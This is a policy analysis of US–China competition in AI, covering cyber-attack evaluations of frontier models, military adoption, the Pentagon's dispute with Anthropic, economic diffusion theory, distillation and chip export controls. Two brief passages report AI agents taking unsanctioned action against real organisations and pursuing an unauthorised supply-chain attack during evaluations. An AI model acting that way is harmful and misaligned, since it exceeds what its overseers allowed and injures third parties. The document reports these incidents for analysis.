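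### Weapons research

The largest claims are about AI speeding up science. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century. The United States would still not have deployed all twelve of the missile submarines it is now building, which depend on staying hidden.

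Experts disagree about whether anything like this will happen. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science, because researchers might keep a wrong theory longer if AI let them make good predictions from it. In undersea sensing, researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. When the OpenAI paper appeared in February 2026, no one had confirmed a breakthrough. According to the paper, the case for faster science is getting stronger, but very few people have measured the effect.

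Even after a real discovery, engineers must build and test a working device, and a factory must produce it in quantity. The Pentagon's Open Arsenal project aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". That may be possible for jamming software, but not for a submarine. The leading country would have the advantage of secrecy from the start, however, because research inside a data centre is very hard to observe from outside. A rival might learn of a new weapon only after the leader had built it.

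### Cyber operations

A gap in cyber capability can matter much sooner, because an attacker who obtains a better model can use it against an opponent's networks as soon as it is running, without waiting for equipment to be manufactured and delivered.

After breaking into one computer, an intruder usually still has to map the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and gain wider control at each stage. Britain's AISI built its simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whether a model can link all these steps. This is the 32-step, 20-hour exercise in which the Chinese models fell well short of the American ones. The model starts with access to the network and succeeds only if it takes over the entire network. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes operational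 technology, the computers that control physical machinery.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
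| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as good at The Last Ones. Two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before. The first version got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial controls. In The Last Ones, that version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to finishing the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

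Both simulations are easier than an attack on a real military network. No defenders try to stop the intruder, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Many hospitals, suppliers and local utilities may fit that description, but a military command network should be better defended.

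AISI also measures how long a task a model can complete. It takes tasks that human experts have timed or estimated, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If Chinese models follow the same path *L* months later, the American models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

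2^(*L*/4.7).

With a four-month lead, the leading country could give its models attacks that would take an expert 1.8 times as long as those a rival's models could handle. A nine-month lead would raise that to 3.8 times.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both rose well above this trend, and AISI could not tell whether progress had permanently sped up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds in *The AI Security Landscape* that recent models are in line with long-term trends, citing a forecast of software engineering scores that proved roughly right. The two positions are compatible because they rest on different tests. But if the newest cyber skills did come from a sudden jump, past lags are a weaker guide to when other countries will have them.

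#### The defenders' head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, according to daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*. Restricted release of this kind gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers have an equally capable model. AISI staff have done similar defensive work, using a range of frontier models over two weeks to search a test copy of AISI's own research platform for security errors. They found and fixed several real ones.

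The head start lasts until attackers steal the model, build an equivalent or get one from someone else. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, but warned that this does not predict when they will match the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Defenders also have to use that time to fix their software. A software company must write each repair and then every customer must install it, so an organisation that takes a year to update its machines gains little from a six-month warning.

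A lead in AI can strengthen American cyber defence or cyber attack, because the same model can help with both. Defenders and attackers both look for a flaw in software and test whether an intruder could use it. The defender then fixes the flaw, while the attacker exploits it. A government with early access to the model has to choose between these uses for each flaw it finds. If it reports the flaw, the repair also protects Chinese networks that run the same software. If it keeps the flaw secret for its own operations, American users stay exposed.

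A military also needs its AI agents to stay within their orders when they attack. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an inquiry into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. An agent that did this during a military operation could hit a neutral country, so a more capable model is of limited use to a commander who cannot predict what it will attack.

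### Months of lead and years of absorption

Outside cyber operations, a lead of four to nine months has to survive a process that takes years. The Cipher Brief argues that this makes the lead "effectively meaningless" from a military standpoint. That goes too far, because both countries face the delay. Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months, and that American and Chinese forces need *a*₁ and *a*₂ months to turn a new capability into something troops can use. American forces will then have it first by

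*L* + *a*₂ − *a*₁ months.

If the United States has a seven-month lead in AI and both armed forces take three years to absorb a new model, the United States still has a seven-month advantage, but three years later. If China needs only two years, its forces have the capability five months before American ones (7 + 24 − 36 = −5). These numbers are invented, but they show why absorption matters. A process that takes years can easily differ between two countries by more than the few months that separate their models.

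Horowitz and colleagues identify three ways integration can fail. New AI may not work with older equipment, people may not understand the AI they work with, and organisations that use AI may not work well with one another. The last problem also affects alliances, since partners adopt AI at different speeds. The remedies are training, joint exercises and changes to command procedures, and Horowitz and colleagues warn military leaders not to rush them.

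Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use because they lack things like clean data, secure systems and clear authority. The U.S. Navy spent more than a year just preparing its AI strategy.

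#### The Pentagon's acceleration strategy

Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to shorten this process in January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, Department of War (2026), he ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". His main instructions were:

- AI suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release.
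- Seven projects, including Agent Network and Open Arsenal, must each have a single leader, report every month and give a first demonstration within six months.
- The department's three million civilian and military staff should have access to leading American models, including on classified networks.
- A new board may waive internal rules that slow adoption, unless a statute requires them.
- Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

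In the memorandum, Hegseth accepts more risk in return for speed. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. Horowitz and colleagues had earlier argued nearly the opposite, that safety in a weapon is the same thing as effectiveness and that a military that hurries may end up with unreliable systems.

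The 30-day rule deals with the age of the models, which is the easiest part of the problem, but it could matter a good deal in the long run. The memorandum also calls for modular systems, in which one component can replace another. Once the secure networks, data and contracts exist, the military might be able to swap in each new model quickly, and America's lead in models would then add more to its military power. But every new model makes different mistakes, so staff would have to test it and operators would have to learn when to distrust it, though Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove includes testing and certification.

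Other parts of the government may also slow the plan. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a naval officer, Courtney, compares the 30-day rule with binding requirements that Congress wrote into the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Cipher Brief reported that funding had not kept up with the strategy's goals.

China's government can draw more directly on its technology companies, which might shorten procurement, but its armed forces would still have to train officers and rewrite doctrine. The Cipher Brief describes only one military use of DeepSeek's models, a non-combat one in modernising health care for the Chinese armed forces.

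### Who controls the models?

Even a military that absorbed AI quickly would need permission to use it, because private companies hold the American lead and decide what to build and on what terms to sell it. Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. Within eight months the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

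The dispute grew out of the clause on "any lawful use". Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new clause, and it refused on the 26th. He declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the later appeals court opinion, which gives this chronology.

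Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the difference. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", who the Washington court held need not have hostile intentions.

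The Pentagon had some reason to fear that troops could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Officials had evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation under its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer's training choices affect what a model will refuse to do, so a customer can have a model without fully controlling it.

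The Pentagon punished its supplier but still did not get the model on the terms it wanted. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", a broader description than the two prohibitions in the court's account. He said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He had earlier called Mythos, which can find and repair security flaws, a "separate national security moment" that the government was handling as a whole. The United States therefore had one of the world's strongest cyber models while its military was in dispute with the company that made it.

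The practical damage depends on how good the alternatives are. OpenAI has a Pentagon contract, and the department has planned to put xAI's Grok on its classified networks, so the military would not lose the whole American lead by losing one supplier. The effect on other companies is harder to judge, since they may accept the government's terms to avoid the same treatment or decide that defence work is not worth the risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling could reach any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings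 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The same problem applies to computing power, where America's lead is largest. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring "compute mobilisation latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the moment the capacity is ready. A country with several times its rival's computing power could be slower to use it in a crisis if private companies owned the chips and had already committed them to customers.

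## Does inventing AI matter more than using it?

The countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions did not always invent the technology behind them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the gains went to the country that used a new technology most widely. If AI follows that pattern, an American lead of several months in frontier models matters less than how many American firms use AI. The rival theory, that the inventing country gains most, explains Ding's historical cases less well. But it might fit AI better than it fit steam or electricity, because AI may be able to do research.

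### Two theories of economic power

The leading-sector view, which favours inventors, holds that every era has a few new, fast-growing industries, such as textiles in the First Industrial Revolution and chemicals in the Second, and that the country that dominates them captures the gains and pulls ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a summary by Daniel Drezner of Tufts University, who wrote that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that accepts this view will fund cutting-edge research, train top experts and stop its most valuable technology from leaking abroad, an approach that American policy on advanced chips fits.

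Ding starts from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well in combination with other inventions. He expects such a technology to raise productivity only after a long delay, because thousands of firms have to work out how to use it. During the delay, a country pulls ahead by having the best "skill infrastructure", Ding's term for the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors can create an electric motor, but fitting motors into breweries and sawmills takes engineers in every town. Once firms in many industries have adopted the technology, productivity rises across the economy, and the country can outgrow its rivals.

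### The industrial revolutions

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises and criticises Ding's historical cases and includes his reply. Ding argues that Britain led the First Industrial Revolution because machines spread through so many of its industries. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes gave lectures at night.

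In the Second Industrial Revolution, German scientists made famous breakthroughs in chemistry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next, and applied basic chemical processes in many of them. They were usually not the inventors. According to a New Yorker article quoted on Princeton University Press's page for the book, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, four industries often credited with America's rise.

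Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different results. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s, so the leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would have taken over economic leadership. It did not, and computers spread faster and further through the American economy, where universities had built up computer science degrees. The United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

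Three revolutions are a small sample, and Ding developed his theory partly from them, so they cannot fully test it. He also compares software engineering training and computer adoption across a larger group of countries. This is a more independent test, but it covers only one technology.

### What the reviewers dispute

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was too small to overtake the United States. By his figures, it had about a third of America's population and would have needed three times the output per person. He also blames political complacency, noting that Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that Japan had about half of America's population and an economy that reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's now. This reply works well for Japan but less well for China,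 which has four times America's population and could match its total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding prefers a measure that combines an economy's size with its efficiency, but total size is arguably the better guide for a war of production.

Although Drezner earlier summarised the leading-sector view, he finds the history persuasive. He objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because a government would have to know which technology is general-purpose before it has spread. Ding answers that researchers can identify candidates early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also doubts that any politician would act on a theory whose rewards arrive decades later. In reply, Ding cites the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law that funds chip manufacturing and research, "provided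 they are fully implemented".

The theory is also vague about what a country should do. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, ask which kinds of training institutions work, and Ding concedes that he does not specify them. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block domestic use of a technology, as the Trump administration has tried to do with renewable energy, and that adoption can depend on foreign suppliers.

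Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, welcomes a book about how people use technology, because so many histories are about inventors. But he asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, and by what measure.

### Who uses AI more?

Seow's question applies to China, where two government bodies have published adoption rates about 50 percentage points apart. In late 2026 the planning agency put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The industry ministry said more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, as reported in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both outlets are state media, and neither explains what counts as use. Both figures could be true if, for instance, the planning agency counted an industry as using AI once some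 of its firms did.

American figures vary almost as much. The best official source is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in that time. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share that had rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

The survey's wording has a large effect on the results. Willison (2026) traces the changes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of those with 250 or more employees said yes in September 2025. It then asked about AI in any business function, and about 30% of that group said yes by February 2026. Much of that jump probably came from the broader question. Since 19 October 2026, the survey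 has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order, so later answers may not be comparable with earlier ones either.

When the survey question's wording stayed the same, firms predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate in June was in line with that. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, and the October result was slightly higher.

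Other researchers measure AI adoption differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by employment, so larger firms count for more. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses corporate spending data from the company Ramp, which miss workers who use free tools. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, includes a survey of individuals. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of the bank's small-business programme. For China, Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) reports surveys by the accounting firm KPMG and the recruitment site Zhaopin.

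| Country | What the figure counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Businesses using AI in any function | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| United States | The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| United States | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
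| United States | Individuals using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| United States | Graduates of the Goldman Sachs programme | Aug 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |
| China | Larger manufacturers | Late 2026 | Over 30% | Global Times |
| China | "Key industries" | Late 2026 | Over 80% | Xinhua |
| China | Firms with AI agents in their IT departments | Third quarter of 2026 | 81% | Xinhua |
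| China | Professionals using AI at least weekly | 2026 | 97.5% | Xinhua |

None of the American figures in the table is directly comparable with a Chinese one. The Census figures from November 2025 to early October 2026 can be compared with one another. KPMG's 81% for China can be compared with its worldwide figure of 69%, which suggests that Chinese firms are ahead of the average, but not that they are ahead of American firms. The closest comparison between the two countries is of larger firms. The figure for China's larger manufacturers is over 30%, while Willison's chart shows 33.5% for American firms with 100 to 249 employees and 40.7% for those with 250 or more. But the American figures cover every industry, and the two governments may define AI differently. At most, the figures show no sign of a large gap between the two countries' larger firms.

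Counts of individual users have similar problems. An official Chinese institute found more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, about half the population, up from 602 million six months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). Microsoft's ranking is more useful because it estimates usage in many countries by one method. It placed the United States 24th in the second half of 2025, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates near the top, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). Developing frontier models does not guarantee that a country's people will use them the most.

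In all these shares, a firm that drafts its advertisements with AI also counts the same as one that has reorganised its work around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Only 15% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Global Times acknowledges that high costs and fragmented uses still hold back adoption in China.

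### China's "AI Plus" policy

China's government has set official targets and deadlines for AI adoption. Its "AI Plus" initiative, introduced in 2024, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, services, public administration and everyday life. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) reports targets of more than 70% penetration of AI-enabled devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that officials intend to deepen the initiative throughout the 2026–30 five-year plan.

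More than 30 national pilot bases in China let companies test applications and turn the results into standards, which should lower costs for later adopters. One base in the eastern city of Jinan specialises in industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects, according to Xinhua. The planning agency's priorities include mining, work at heights and disaster response.

This resembles what Ding's theory would recommend, but he did not expect China to do better than the United States. He told The Wire China that the United States was better at spreading key technologies. In his book, he attributes this partly to America's advantages in software engineering training and in firms' use of information technology. In his reply to the reviewers, he also suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demand for skills. He judged the United States to be ahead in 2024, before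 AI Plus could have had much effect. His view also shows that the adoption argument need not be an argument against American leadership. Ding objects to policies that guard inventions while neglecting skills, and he singles out the exclusion of Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

Robots are the most visible sign of China's emphasis on use. According to BCG, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. This is good evidence that Chinese factories are automating quickly, but weaker evidence that they are adopting AI, since many industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. The figure also partly reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing. BCG estimates that China has half as many robots per worker as the United States, and expects it to overtake by 2030 at current growth rates. Such ratios depend heavily on which workers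 are counted.

### Revenue and productivity

Under the leading-sector view, the relevant measure would be AI companies' revenue, which is where the United States has its clearest advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly ten times as much as China's top six developers. The 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) that China's industry ministry reports for the country's "core AI industry" is not comparable, because it covers more than 6,600 companies.

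Revenue understates how much Chinese customers use AI, because Chinese models are cheap. In May 2026, according to BCG, a million tokens cost $1.71 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and $11.25 with GPT-5.5, so a dollar bought more than six times as many tokens with Kimi. BCG projected that China would process over half of the world's tokens in the second quarter. Token counts can overstate use, however, since people may use cheap tokens on trivial tasks. Low prices also pass much of the benefit from the company that built the model to the companies that use it. Those gains would show up in the output of factories and shops rather than in the accounts of AI developers.

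So far, few firms report such gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. American productivity has grown quickly, but Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the improvement began four or five years earlier and was not due to generative AI.

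Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour worked, which would compound to almost 20% over ten years. The two estimates measure different kinds of productivity, but this cannot explain most of the gap.

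The lack of measured gains does not settle which theory is right. Ding expects a long delay before gains appear, and the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, not long before the productivity boom of the 1990s, that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But gains could also be missing because AI is less useful than its developers claim. A European Central Bank survey from late 2025, which CFR describes, gives Ding more specific support. It found that only 7% of European firms used AI significantly, and that the obstacle firms named most often was a lack of AI skills.

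### A worked illustration

A made-up example shows how a weaker model could do more for an economy. Suppose that a country's gain in output, *G*, is the share of its workers who use AI, *a*, multiplied by the average gain per user, *g*:

*G* = *a* × *g*.

Suppose Country A has the better model, which makes each user 10% more productive, but only 20% of its workers use it. Country B's model makes each user 8% more productive, and 40% of its workers use it.

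- Country A: 0.20 × 10% = 2%
- Country B: 0.40 × 8% = 3.2%

Country A could catch up by raising adoption to 32%. If adoption stayed at 20%, it would need a model that added 16% per user.

The example treats the quality of a model and the number of its users as independent, but a better model should attract more users, and some difficult jobs may be possible only with the best one. Firms in Country B might also rent Country A's model, in which case B would have both advantages and A would collect the fees.

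### The case for the frontier

Leadership in frontier AI can pay for itself, because customers pay for the best models and their money helps buy the chips that train the next ones. The leading American technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, compared with $63 billion in China, and BCG expects the American figure to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The three largest American cloud providers have contracts for more than $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

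This cycle depends on adoption too, because the revenue comes from customers who have found a use for AI. Some of the money circulates among the AI companies themselves. Since 2024, American AI developers, chip designers, cloud providers and investors have announced more than $1.5 trillion in deals with one another. BCG warns that a default at one major company could spread quickly to the rest.

The stronger argument for leading at the frontier is that AI might speed up its own improvement by automating research, which the steam engine could not do. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI's ability to replicate itself could also become the main driver of its spread. If copies of an AI system could do an engineer's work, a firm would not have to wait for schools to train the engineers who are central to Ding's theory, though it would still have to reorganise its work and decide how far to trust the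 system.

To include this effect in the earlier example, suppose automated research makes the gain per user grow 30% a year in Country A and 10% a year in Country B, while adoption stays at 20% and 40%.

| Year | Country A's gain in output | Country B's gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Country A overtakes Country B in the third year even though half as many of its workers use AI. This result depends on the gain per user continuing to grow faster in Country A. If Country B's developers could copy each improvement soon after it appeared, the gain per user would grow at the same rate in both countries, and Country B would stay ahead.

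## How fast do other countries catch up?

Chinese developers have usually matched a new American capability in about half a year, and countries with much less computing power can often download the resulting models. A follower saves time by learning from the leader, but it still needs chips. Epoch AI says a laboratory with little compute can keep up by improving its algorithms and data faster than laboratories with more compute, reproducing their innovations, or training on the output of their models. It can overtake the leader only by improving faster, because the other two methods require another laboratory to be ahead.

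### How AI capability spreads

When a laboratory publishes a new method, rivals can use it without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese laboratories, short of chips, began to share their work and build on existing models. DeepSeek built R1 from its existing V3 model, so it spent less than $300,000 on post-training, the stage that turns a general model into a more specialised one. But developers choose what to publish. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 report.

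Open-weight models spread capability fastest because users abroad can download them instead of building their own. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million, with over 180,000 models derived from them. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects that smaller countries could compete better if demand moved towards cheap models that are good enough, though it calls its conclusions speculative. Downloading a model does not teach users how to train the next one, and laboratories could stop releasing weights. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, Chinese laboratories are moving towards closed models, although DeepSeek published V4's weights in April 2026.

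Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that seldom appears in papers, such as which approaches failed. Many researchers trained in China now work in America. China could gain a great deal if they went home, but most of the established ones have stayed.

Theft could be an even faster way to catch up. A model's weights are a set of files, and a thief who copied them would have the finished model without paying to train it. The thief would still need chips to run it and would learn little about how to build its successor. Stolen training methods would help for longer. Companies may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it, so the number of public cases is not a reliable measure of how often theft happens.

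Training also gets cheaper as algorithms improve, because developers need less computing to reach the same capability. A laboratory that waits a year can match last year's model for a fraction of the original cost. The leader applies the same improvements to more chips, so cheaper training helps a follower keep up but does not by itself close the gap.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work or write out the reasoning that leads to a known answer. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

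Anthropic made the most detailed company accusation on 23 February 2026. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the laboratories allegedly used resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 such accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

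Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which it matched to individual researchers. Its post describes these methods but omits the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much each company gained. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of them and DeepSeek for less than 1%, yet two months later DeepSeek released a model that the Council on Foreign Relations judged to be probably the strongest Chinese one.

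On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) to the list of accused companies, alleged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and called it the core of these companies' strategy. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Moonshot AI allegedly trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, then the best American model on sale. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

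Part of the case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek therefore cannot have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, though it might have used it for later versions.

Critics of the accusations mostly dispute how unusual distillation is and how much of China's progress it explains. After Anthropic's post, Fortune (2026) described a debate about where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Svab interviewed ten defence and cybersecurity experts for The Epoch Times. Some thought distillation was the main reason Chinese models are so efficient, while others credited China's wider capacity for innovation.

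A developer could measure how much distillation helps by training the same model twice, with and without the output of American models. Anthropic's post contains no such comparison, and the agencies claim "significantly shorter" development times in their summary but give no figure. The evidence that distillation happened on a large scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that Chinese progress depends on it.

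Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because Chinese companies need advanced chips to do it at scale. This is only partly right. Training on Claude's answers does take chips, but Anthropic's computers generate those answers, so distillation reduces the computing power a follower has to supply.

American developers can make distillation harder. The three agencies advise them to look for accounts that run around the clock without human pauses. They also advise giving suspected copiers shallower reasoning or switching them to a weaker model without telling them. This could also degrade service for honest customers whose usage looks suspicious.

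### What slows the spread

A rival cannot distil a model it cannot access, so restricted release, as with Mythos Preview, delays imitators as well as attackers. Keeping training methods secret also slows imitators, although staff may reveal the methods or researchers elsewhere may rediscover them.

A shortage of advanced chips is harder to overcome. Huawei is China's strongest domestic supplier, and its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, the total computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

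Limited access to chip-making tools restricts how far China can expand production. Without machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to make the finest patterns in several passes, and export controls on other equipment make mass production more expensive. Software holds Chinese chips back too. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for these chips as unstable and badly documented compared with Nvidia's, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

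### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted chip-making equipment and sales to particular companies, including Huawei in 2019. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the controls to all advanced chips with certain characteristics. A year later it tightened them, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The new rules judged chips by performance density (computing power relative to chip size) rather than by the speed of the connections between them. They also covered more manufacturing tools and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through middlemen.

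Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export controls. China bought almost $18 billion worth before the Trump administration required a licence to export it in April 2025. The administration lifted the restriction in July, and the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

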